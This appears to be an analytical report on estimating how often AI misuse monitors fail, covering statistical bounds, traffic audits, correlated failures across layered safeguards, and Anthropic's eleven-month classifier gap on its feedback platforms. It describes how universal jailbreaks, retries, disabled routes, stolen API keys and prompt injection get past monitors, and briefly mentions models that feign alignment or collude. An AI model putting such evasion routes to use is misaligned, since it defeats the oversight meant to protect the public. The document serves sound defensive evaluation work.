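Suppose that a monitor catches every harmful item in a test. Its miss rate need not be zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly

p ≤ 3/n

If a monitor catches all 100 harmful items in a test, the result supports a claim that its miss rate is below about 3%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 harmful items with no misses. For biological misuse, experts have to write or check each item, so the cost rises quickly with the number of items.

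Even a perfect score in ChatGPT agent's enforcement test would be weak evidence of a low miss rate. If all 16 expert red-teamers were active during the two days and OpenAI banned every one, the chance of failing to catch such a person could still be as high as 17% under the exact form of the bound. The actual number of accounts may have been higher or lower.

When a test finds some misses, the margin of error depends on the sample size. For the 80.6% recall reported for cybersecurity, it would be about 8 percentage points either way if OpenAI had tested 100 items, and about 2.5 points if it had tested 1,000. OpenAI reported confidence intervals for some of the jailbreak tests in its September card, so it could presumably report them for the monitors too.

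These calculations assume independent trials. If a tester rewords each of 10 basic requests 100 times, the resulting 1,000 items may provide little more evidence than 10 would. With no misses, the bound is 26% for 10 independent trials, compared with 0.3% for 1,000.

The bound also applies only to the kind of item in the test. This limitation is more serious than sample size because more data from the same source can't remove it. Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals, with no monitor running, suggest how much results can vary with the kind of prompt. On OpenAI's usual set of severe biology requests, 94.3% of Sol's responses were safe. On prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier models, OpenAI reported that Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biology requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same prompts, half of which came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out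 of Astra's training data. That is a large improvement, but the test doesn't include the prompts that people will now write to jailbreak Astra.

Patching creates a similar problem. If a developer retrains a monitor on the items it missed and then reruns the test, a perfect score shows mainly that the patch worked on those items. To learn how well the monitor detects new attacks, the developer needs new attackers, or at least items held out of the retraining.

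A test result can also go out of date when the developer changes the underlying model. Some of OpenAI's newer monitors read a model's internal activations, and OpenAI trains and tunes these monitors separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A monitor's recall on one model is therefore weak evidence of its recall on the next. Jailbreak resistance can also worsen in a new model. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI saw this happen in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries in response.

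### Auditing traffic with no flags

A developer can avoid some of these problems by looking for misses in real traffic. It can draw a random sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag and have an auditor check them.

As an invented example, suppose that a monitor raises 1,000 flags in a month that turn out to be correct. The auditor checks a random 5% of the unflagged conversations and finds 3 harmful ones. Then

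estimated misses = 3 / 0.05 = 60

estimated recall = 1,000 / (1,000 + 60) ≈ 0.94

The estimate is rough because it depends on only three misses in the sample. Even if chance is the only source of error, that count is consistent with about 12 to 175 misses in the whole month, which puts recall between 0.85 and 0.99.

The estimate also depends on the auditor being right. If the auditor recognises only half of the harmful conversations in the sample, there were really about 120 misses, and recall was 0.89. Marking harmless conversations as harmful can distort the estimate just as much. With 10 million unflagged conversations, a 5% sample contains 500,000, too many for people to read, so the auditor will probably be another language model. If that model wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 100,000, it will add five false misses to the three real ones. People can correct this by checking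 everything the model marks, but that won't reveal the harmful conversations it failed to mark. This is worrying if the auditing model and the monitor have similar training, because both may miss the same things.

A developer can save effort by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among conversations that the monitor scored just below its threshold. It then divides the number of misses found in each group by that group's sampling rate to estimate the total. But if the auditor checks only 1% of the remaining conversations and finds no misses, that group could still contain up to about 300 at 95% confidence.

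OpenAI looks for misses in production. Its process for fixing vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent included a search for jailbreaks in biology-related traffic, and its investigators supplied some of the test items for GPT-5.6. But investigators look where they expect to find something, so their cases are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate recall. An investigator may still find a kind of attack that a random sample would almost certainly leave out.

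The main weakness of random audits for catastrophic misuse is that most violations in a large sample will be common and fairly minor. If an attacker has one missed conversation in a month, a 5% sample has only a one-in-twenty chance of including it, and the estimated recall will barely change if it does. Audits also require stored records. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used message-level blocking for some customers whose data it does not retain, so nobody can later check what the monitor missed in that traffic. Audits can therefore estimate recall on everyday violations in retained traffic, but evidence about rare and skilled attackers has to come from red teams.

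### From one request to a whole project

The probability that a monitor fails over a whole campaign depends on its miss rate per request, how many answers the attacker needs, how often they can try, and whether a method that works once will work again.

Take an attacker who needs only one answer. With a miss rate of m and k independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

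If a monitor misses 2% of attempts, an attacker who can make 50 attempts without penalty has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one past it. That chance also depends on what the developer does after a flag. It drops to about 6% if the developer bans the attacker after three caught attempts and the attacker cannot open another account.

Suppose an attacker needs 10 answers and the monitor has a 20% miss rate. If misses are independent and each request gets one try, the chance that all 10 pass is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. But the miss rate would also be 20% if one attacker in five had a method that always works and everyone else always failed. The chance that an attacker gets all 10 answers would then be 20%. A test that counts single requests would give the same miss rate in both cases.

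The cases in between are probably more realistic:

| Assumption, with a 20% miss rate per request on a first try | Chance of getting all 10 answers |
|---|---|
| Independent misses, 1 try per answer | 1 in 10 million |
| Independent misses, up to 5 tries per answer | 2% |
| Independent misses, up to 20 tries per answer | 89% |
| 1% of attackers have a method that always works; the rest get 1 try per answer | 1% |
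| 20% of attackers have a method that always works; the rest always fail | 20% |

In the fourth row, only one attacker in a hundred has a reliable method. This is too few to show up clearly in a miss rate of 20%, but it raises the average chance of success about a hundred-thousandfold. For a long project, a safety case depends much more on the share of attackers with a reusable method than on the average miss rate.

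Retries are less dangerous than the table suggests if the developer enforces its rules. An attacker who relies on independent misses needs about 50 attempts to get 10 answers, and the monitor flags about 40 of those attempts, which should be more than enough to justify a ban. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak may trigger no flags, leaving the developer without grounds for a ban.

In its threat model for biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, which frequent refusals or bans would disrupt. For cybersecurity, it expects meaningful help to take dozens to hundreds of turns, and argues that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if every turn needs a separate jailbreak. This reasoning holds only for attackers without a universal jailbreak, which is why OpenAI concentrates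 on finding and blocking universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that universal jailbreaks are the main concern. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take up to hundreds of tool calls. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, or about one in eight of the tasks it could otherwise have solved. If the monitor had missed each step independently at the 19.4% rate from the recall test, a task with three steps that should trigger it would have gone through less than 1% of the time. Unless most of the solved tasks had only one or two such steps, a miss at one step must have made a miss at the next much more likely.

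After further mitigations, the success rate for this attack fell to zero, but the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Some of them allowed long tasks to run to completion. The institute's testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts in real time, which an ordinary attacker cannot, so an ordinary attacker would need longer. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find more.

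Anthropic makes the same distinction in its draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. One of the four scores is for breadth, the number of different targets and tasks on which a technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets zero, and Anthropic notes that a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps of an attack. But the scale rates jailbreaks after somebody has found them and does not estimate how many attackers have one.

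A developer can better estimate the probability of failure over a whole campaign by testing longer sequences. OpenAI asked people with no biology background to complete hour-long quizzes on biological weapons, with and without ChatGPT agent. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI cited this as evidence that users could not gain much by combining individually harmless answers. However, the study had enough participants to detect only a large effect, and the quizzes lasted an hour, while OpenAI expects a real project to take weeks or months.

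For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports a score in which the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. This reflects a persistent attacker much better than an average over single requests does, but OpenAI tested the model without its monitors.

The most direct test would have red-teamers carry out whole projects against the complete system, with bans in force, and measure how many succeed. The 3/n bound would then apply to projects instead of requests. If 60 independent projects all failed, the developer could claim that attackers like its red-teamers would succeed in less than about 5% of projects. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 failed projects, each lasting weeks, and the count would be misleading if the red-teamers had shared their methods.

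## How several safeguards can fail together

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. A request for dangerous help may have to get past the model's refusal training, a monitor on the input, a monitor on the output, and staff who review accounts. How much protection these layers add depends on whether they fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten, where harm requires all ten to fail. If the techniques fail independently, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, it is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

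Engineers call this approach defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for AI and illustrates it with an accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. A B-52 bomber broke up in flight and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, but the last one held. The accident supports having a fourth layer. It also shows that multiplying the layers' separate failure rates can mislead, because one event defeated three layers that, by that calculation, would almost never fail together.

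### The common-cause formula

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure as the simultaneous failure of two or more components because of a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which connects the cause to each component. For two misuse monitors, the cause might be a gap in a set of training examples, and the coupling mechanism might be the developer's decision to train both monitors on that set.

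The simplest calculation for two layers is

q = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) q₁ q₂

q is the probability that both layers fail, q_cc is the probability of a common cause that defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure probabilities when no common cause is present. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) derives the same expression for any number of misuse detectors. Each new detector shrinks the product of the individual failure probabilities but doesn't change q_cc. If q_cc is higher than the developer can accept, better detectors won't help, and the developer has to make the common cause less likely.

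Engineers often estimate q_cc with the beta-factor method, which assumes that a fixed share β of each layer's failures comes from the common cause. Suppose that two layers each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%. Then q_cc is 0.1%, and each layer fails separately about 0.9% of the time. The joint failure probability is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%. This is eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly improve it:

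| β | Two layers at 1% each | Three layers at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), β is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. Developers shouldn't use these values for misuse monitors, because equipment fails by accident, whereas an attacker actively looks for a weakness that all the layers share. A universal jailbreak that defeats every layer is a common cause, so q_cc includes the share of attackers who have one.

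### Bounds from separate tests

Developers usually publish a separate failure rate for each safeguard. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, refusal training failed on 12.1% of one set of hard prompts, and the recall figures for the two monitor stages imply a miss rate of 19.6%. If the two safeguards fail independently, both fail on 0.121 × 0.196, or 2.4%, of such prompts.

The two rates alone do not support that figure. For any two safeguards,

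max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 1) ≤ q ≤ min(q₁, q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are now their total failure rates. The upper limit holds because two safeguards cannot both fail more often than the better one does. For ChatGPT agent, the joint failure rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 12.1%. At zero, the monitor catches every prompt that gets past refusal training. At 12.1% it catches none of them, so adding the monitor achieved nothing on those prompts. The 2.4% depends on the assumption that the monitor misses 19.6% of the prompts that beat refusal training, just as it does in its own test.

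No published result supports that assumption, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on different prompts. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* lists success rates of 88% and 97% for refusal training on two test sets, and 84% for the monitor's reasoning stage on another. The range from 0 to 12.1% is still valid for prompts like those in the harder refusal test, since both safeguards can't fail together more often than refusal training fails. But the range is too wide to be very useful in a risk estimate.

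A measured correlation would narrow it. If ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures,

q = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁) q₂(1 − q₂))

For ChatGPT agent, each 0.1 of correlation adds about 1.3 percentage points to the probability of joint failure, so a correlation of 0.3 would raise it from 2.4% to 6.3%.

Real safeguards can fail together almost as often as the upper limit allows. GPT-5.6's prompt and generation checks apparently both missed 19.4% of the cybersecurity conversations in OpenAI's test, and the most they could both have missed was 20.2%.

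### Tests on the same cases

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures directly. The study concerns software that approves or blocks an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, but it uses the same components as many misuse monitors. Yang ran one set of 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 59:

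| | Judge B caught | Judge B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A caught | 471 | 30 | 501 |
| Judge A missed | 30 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 501 | 59 | 560 |

If the judges' misses were independent, we would expect about 6 joint misses (1.1%), but there were 29 (5.2%). If all the excess came from a common cause, β would be about 46%, far above the usual range for equipment. The rules and one of these judges did much better together. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and the judge missed 10.5%, but they both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

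Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate. When referrals to a human counted as misses, any two judges equaled about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules plus a judge equaled 1.9 to 2.1. Using models from different companies made little difference. For example, one pair of judges from OpenAI and DeepSeek equaled only 1.26 layers.

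Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60. If ChatGPT agent's refusal training and monitor were correlated to the same degree, their joint failure rate would be about 7% to 10%, not 2.4%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published the correlation for ChatGPT agent.

The good result for the rules also has limits. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems and related topics, which they were not written to cover. On another team's test set, where every layer missed most cases, pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. No one in the study tried to evade the layers, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Yang concludes that the study detected no correlation between rules and judges but did not establish that they are independent.

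Safeguards can fail together even when they have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose that a fifth of harmful requests are hard, and that two monitors each miss a random half of the hard ones, independently of each other, and catch everything else. Each monitor misses 10% of all harmful requests. Both miss a quarter of the hard requests, or 5% of the total, which is five times the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

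*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a decades-old experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested independently written programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. Programs written by different AI models show the same pattern. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among five such programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

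It is unclear how much of the overlap between AI safeguards comes from difficulty. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges run from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attributed 71% of the overlap between most of their safeguards to difficulty on one model and 34% on another. The cause affects which remedy will work, though not the joint failure rate. Retraining two monitors on different data will not help much if both miss a request because it looks harmless.

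### What misuse safeguards have in common

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by argument instead of experiment. They considered seven alignment techniques, which aim to make an AI system's own behaviour safe, and judged which of them would fail under each of seven conditions, including a sudden jump in capability and a model that pretends to be aligned.

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training share most of their weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. A version that uses feedback from another AI and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, are both vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to a model drawing the wrong lessons from its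 safety training.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is inconsistent in places. For example, their table lists one technique as safe from deception and collusion, but they warn in the text that it may be prone to both. Their conclusions are about misbehaviour by the AI, so they do not transfer to misuse monitors. But a developer can apply the same method to its misuse safeguards by listing possible common causes of failure and checking which safeguards each would defeat. Eslamimehr names base models, training data, definitions of prohibited content and infrastructure as common causes. The people who run the system are another.

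| Common cause | How it could defeat several safeguards | Would a test of all the safeguards on the same prompts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Monitors built from one model family may misread the same request | Yes, if the test includes such requests |
| Training data | No safeguard has learned from examples of a certain kind of attack | Only if the test items come from elsewhere |
| Definition of harm | The written policy leaves out a dangerous technique, so every safeguard allows it | No, if the testers label items by the same policy |
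| Configuration switch | One setting turns off several safeguards | No, because testers run the system with everything on |
| Operator | The same team grants an unsafe exemption and dismisses the resulting alerts | Only in a drill that includes the team |

Some of these causes are present in Anthropic's published design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained on synthetic data, using a written constitution that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic built several of them from its Claude Haiku models to guard the larger Claude Opus 4. This approach is sensible, but an omission in the constitution could affect all the classifiers.

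Configuration is a different kind of common cause, because one setting can disable monitors that make completely different mistakes. The flag that disabled blocking and logging on some of Anthropic's contractor traffic removed both the immediate defence and the record staff would have needed for a later review. Refusal training is useful here despite its weaknesses, because it is part of the model and stays in place when somebody switches off the monitors.

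Components that look like layers may not be redundant. In both the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe and ChatGPT agent's two-stage monitor, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first passes on, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage missed 5% of harmful exchanges, a developer who mistook them for independent layers would report a joint miss rate of 0.25%, but the real rate would be between 5% and 10%. Anthropic reduces this problem by setting a low threshold for the first stage, which then misses fewer harmful exchanges but also passes on many harmless ones.

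### The case for layers that overlap

Supporters of layered safeguards can accept all this and still recommend them. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second safeguard reduces the risk if it blocks anything that the first one lets through. The two judges in Yang's table missed many of the same cases, but using both still cut the miss rate by about half, from 10.5% to 5.2%. It would be a mistake to claim a rate of 1.1%, which assumes that the judges' misses are independent.

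The gain from combining safeguards can be much smaller when an attacker targets the combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and ran automated attacks designed to get past them. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, provided nearly all the protection. Without it, 57% of attacks succeeded against the other six together, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. Combining the results of separate attacks on each of the six had suggested 47%, so the improvement was less than half of what was expected. None of the four pairs of safeguards they also tested did better than its stronger member alone.

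Each safeguard also adds false alarms. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the model alone. Adding up the refusals of the separate safeguards had given an estimate of 60%. Few companies could sell a model that refused so often, so most would have to loosen some of the safeguards.

A stronger reply is that developers can design for diversity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for instance, proposes spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. Yang's results support using different mechanisms but give little reason to expect much benefit from using different vendors. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measured joint failures among monitors that check payments and recommends giving the monitors different sources of evidence instead of just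 adding more.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that probes on a model's activations pick up signals that complement those of a separate classifier, and they combined the two in the second stage of their system. In over 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The same research suggests that a single classifier that reads each output together with its input may work better than two that read inputs and outputs separately. Red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries with the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 with the single one. These counts are small, though, and if the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

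Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. Yang found that judge B misses only 10.5% of dangerous actions, but adding it to judge A helps no more than adding an independent layer that misses 49%. Yang also found that extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A developer who reported only the rule layer's score would therefore have claimed an improvement even though the whole system was no safer.

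### Measuring joint failure

To avoid assuming independence, a developer has to test all its safeguards on the same attempts and record each result. In normal operation, the first safeguard to block a request ends the process, so the developer doesn't learn whether the others would have caught it. In a test, the developer can record every safeguard's decision without blocking the request, then publish the count for each combination of catches and misses. Two safeguards need a table with four cells, like the one for Yang's judges, and three need eight.

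A partial measurement of joint failure is easier to produce. The developer can collect the prompts that got past refusal training and measure the monitor's miss rate on those alone. For ChatGPT agent, multiplying that rate by 12.1%, the share of test prompts that got past refusal training, would give the rate at which both safeguards fail on the refusal test set, without assuming that they fail independently.

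The table must also state what counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not, and this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. For a misuse monitor, a flag sent to a review queue should count as a catch only if staff would act on it in time.

Measuring the rate of rare joint failures accurately requires large tests. Yang's 1.3% joint miss rate for the rules and a judge is based on 7 joint misses, so the true rate for actions of that kind could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

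Even a large joint table does not cover the prompts an attacker will write for the complete system, so Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the success rate of attacks on the assembled safeguards as a separate quantity. A developer needs that rate to estimate the risk, and the table to see which safeguards contribute to it.

Until a developer has these results, it can report how its estimate changes with the assumed correlation between failures. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, first multiplies the bypass rates of its layers, then repeats the calculation with correlated failures because three of the layers rely on similar analysis of meaning. For ChatGPT agent, this would mean reporting the full range up to 12.1% alongside the 2.4%.

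Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a joint table. Yang published every layer's verdict on all 1,119 cases in the study, including the harmless ones, but withheld the text of the cases. An AI developer could likewise publish the counts and keep the prompts private, which would give outside readers the joint failure rate without showing attackers how to make the layers fail together.

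## What deployed systems have shown about monitors that did not work

Testers can measure how often several safeguards miss the same request, but they run such tests with every safeguard switched on. Evidence about monitors that were off, or that caught an attacker too late, has to come from deployed systems. The most detailed case is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the second in its series assessing catastrophic risks from all its models. For eleven months, the classifiers meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms.

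### One flag, eleven months

Anthropic's human-feedback platforms did not have these classifiers from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. On such platforms, contractors talk to a model and judge its answers, and the developer uses their judgements to improve its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms during that period and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

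The cause was a software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Staff watching the review queue would have seen nothing unusual, because the queue is also empty when nobody is misusing the model.

A company-wide uptime figure would probably have hidden the fault too, because the classifiers could run normally on the public products while this route had none. On the platforms themselves, the classifiers were off for about 11 of the first 14 months, so they were available roughly 20% of the time.

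Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". The third-party guide *CB Threat Models* explains that CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the danger that a model helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known chemical or biological weapons. These people are roughly the novices who are the main concern in a misuse safety case. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and Anthropic conceded in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. That job could have given the attacker access to an unmonitored model without a jailbreak or a stolen password.

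Anthropic found the gap some time after publishing its first Risk Report in February 2026, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). The Next Web does not say how staff noticed it. They could have found it much earlier by sending one plainly harmful test request through the platform and checking that the classifiers blocked it. Red-teamers on the platforms did send hundreds of such requests, but perhaps nobody thought it odd that no classifier intervened, because developers often test a model's own refusals with the monitors off.

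In April 2026, a tip from outside the company revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A drill that measures response time from the moment of an alert would have counted only those 90 minutes, which is less than 0.5% of the time the model was exposed.

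### What the later scan could find

Although the flag had stopped the logging of alerts, Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content and ran it over every human turn from the affected period. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read some of them:

| Source of the transcripts | Marked high risk | Read by staff |
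|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. Most of the conversations were short, and Anthropic argues that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated use over weeks, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

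This is fairly good evidence that no contractor openly pursued a weapons project, but weaker evidence that no careful attacker hid one. Anthropic's footnote gave a red-teaming role as one route an attacker could use, and harmful questions from a red-teamer would look like normal work. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Finding nothing concerning in a random 30 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 34 concerning transcripts among the 378.

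The scan also had its own miss rate, which no published account gives. If it read only the human turns, as The Next Web's description suggests, it would have had trouble catching an innocent-looking question that drew out a dangerous answer. To see how much the miss rate matters, suppose there was a 1% chance before the scan that one contractor had run a serious project. The clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1% if the scan and the manual check together would have caught such a project 90% of the time, but only to about 0.5% if they would have caught it half the time.

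The argument from short conversations also has a gap, because a patient person could have spread a project of several dozen questions across many short sessions. Each contractor averaged about 2,700 exchanges over the period, though most of these were presumably assigned work. Anthropic could rule out such a project more convincingly by reviewing each person's whole history than by measuring conversation length.

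The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's premise that harm needs sustained use. Someone stuck on one step of a project may need only one answer. If so, a short conversation can be dangerous, and a monitor has to catch it the first time. Anthropic's premise is more plausible for a novice, who is likely to get stuck at many steps, than for a trained biologist.

Even with a perfect scan, Anthropic would only have learned what had already happened. Someone who began a weapons project in May 2025 would have had almost a year to finish it before anybody looked.

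### What the February report got wrong

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the earlier of the two reports, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It used the same words for Mythos Preview in April, the month the gap ended. In August it rated the risk as low. It also changed the February rating to low, explaining that the first assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

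The gap contradicts several of the February report's statements, some more clearly than others:

- Anthropic described the report as an assessment of its "activities as a whole". This was false, because the report left out a route used by about 50,000 people.
- It listed real-time classifier guards among the protections for its ASL-3 models, those that need its stricter set of safeguards. The classifiers existed, but the statement was false for everything on the feedback platforms.
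- It listed manual vetting of users who have exemptions from the classifiers. This may have been true of the customers Anthropic had in mind. But the contractors had an exemption in practice, and Anthropic had not vetted them.
- The "very low" rating depended on the statements above, and Anthropic has withdrawn it.

The gap does not suggest that Anthropic had failed to fix the jailbreaks it knew of, or that its classifiers, where they were running, performed worse than it believed.

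Most of the February report's evidence concerned those matters. Its assessment of the ASL-3 models first covers which jailbreaks to prioritise, then which highly effective universal jailbreaks are publicly known, how available they are, and how Anthropic remedies them. The supporting work consisted of bug bounties, other red teaming, and searches for universal jailbreaks in wide circulation. This is a sensible way to study novices, who are more likely to copy a published method than to invent one, but of the four factors in a monitor's working probability, it provides evidence only about detection and, to some extent, response. The gap was a failure of coverage or availability, and a bounty hunter who attacks the public product cannot discover that the classifiers are missing from a different product.

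thezvi draws the practical conclusion that if somebody claimed to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had literally gone around them and not found a jailbreak to get through. A safety case should therefore say how the developer knows that the monitor is running on every route, with evidence as specific as its evidence on jailbreaks.

Anthropic gave no probabilities for "very low" and "low", so it is unclear how much the risk estimate changed. The new rating could mean that the risk was 20% higher than Anthropic had thought, or ten times higher. In discussing the report's misalignment rating, which uses the same words, thezvi complains that they lack a strict definition.

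The reason for the change is also open to interpretation. The gap could justify a higher rating even if it was very unlikely to have caused harm, because the chance of harm while it was open can be higher than the chance estimated after the scan that harm had occurred. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist that it does not know about. That is probably the better reason for a higher rating today, since the gap is closed.

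### Gaps that Anthropic chose

The feedback platforms lost their protection by mistake, but Anthropic has also deliberately left parts of its monitoring incomplete. Its October 2024 plan, reproduced in its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), set out four layers of safeguards: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that run on stored records, and a process for finding and patching jailbreaks.

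The first layer includes exemptions for work, such as safety testing, that is impossible if a classifier blocks the relevant content. Anthropic planned to evaluate each partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its project, and to treat this vetting as a "compensating control" for the missing safeguards.

Vetting can keep out an organisation with bad intentions, but not a dishonest employee or a thief who uses an approved organisation's account.

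In August, Anthropic considered a more unusual version of this problem, in which an AI agent with an exemption reads a web page containing hidden instructions (a technique called prompt injection) and starts working for the attacker. Anthropic judged it extremely unlikely that this would give meaningful help with a biological weapon. In support, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that anybody who could reliably hijack agents would already have a strong financial motive to do it for free computing on ordinary tasks, yet no large operation of that kind has come to light.

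The argument is reasonable for prompt injection, but criminals do steal API keys to use models for free. In one case that Anthropic disrupted, an attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. If the key's owner had been exempt from the biological classifiers, the attacker would have been able to use the model without them during that time.

Anthropic's use of offline monitoring has varied more. In the 2024 plan, it was one of the four main layers. The February 2026 report has a subsection on it, but the summary of Anthropic's main ASL-3 protections leaves it out and lists only the real-time classifiers, vetting and the work on jailbreaks. By August, the company was again giving more weight to stored records. It argued for 30-day data retention partly because it had seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks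 only by comparing many requests over time.

That experience suggests that a monitor reading one request at a time misses a substantial share of attacks of this kind, although nobody has published the miss rate.

A developer can keep records of activity without reading most of them. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents illustrates this, although it looks for misbehaviour by the AI rather than misuse by people. thezvi quotes sampling rates of 25% for one important class of agent actions and 0.2% for some other internal traffic. If a developer sampled customers' requests at 0.2%, an attacker whose project took 60 requests would have only an 11% chance of having any of them read.

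Filtering alerts also loses some cases. In tests of the same internal system, a second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the correct alerts. Such a filter is hard to avoid when staff read only about 50 cases a week. A safety case for misuse monitoring should therefore use the recall that remains after filtering.

### What records of caught misuse can show

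Threat reports such as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describe the behaviour of real attackers, which laboratory tests do not.

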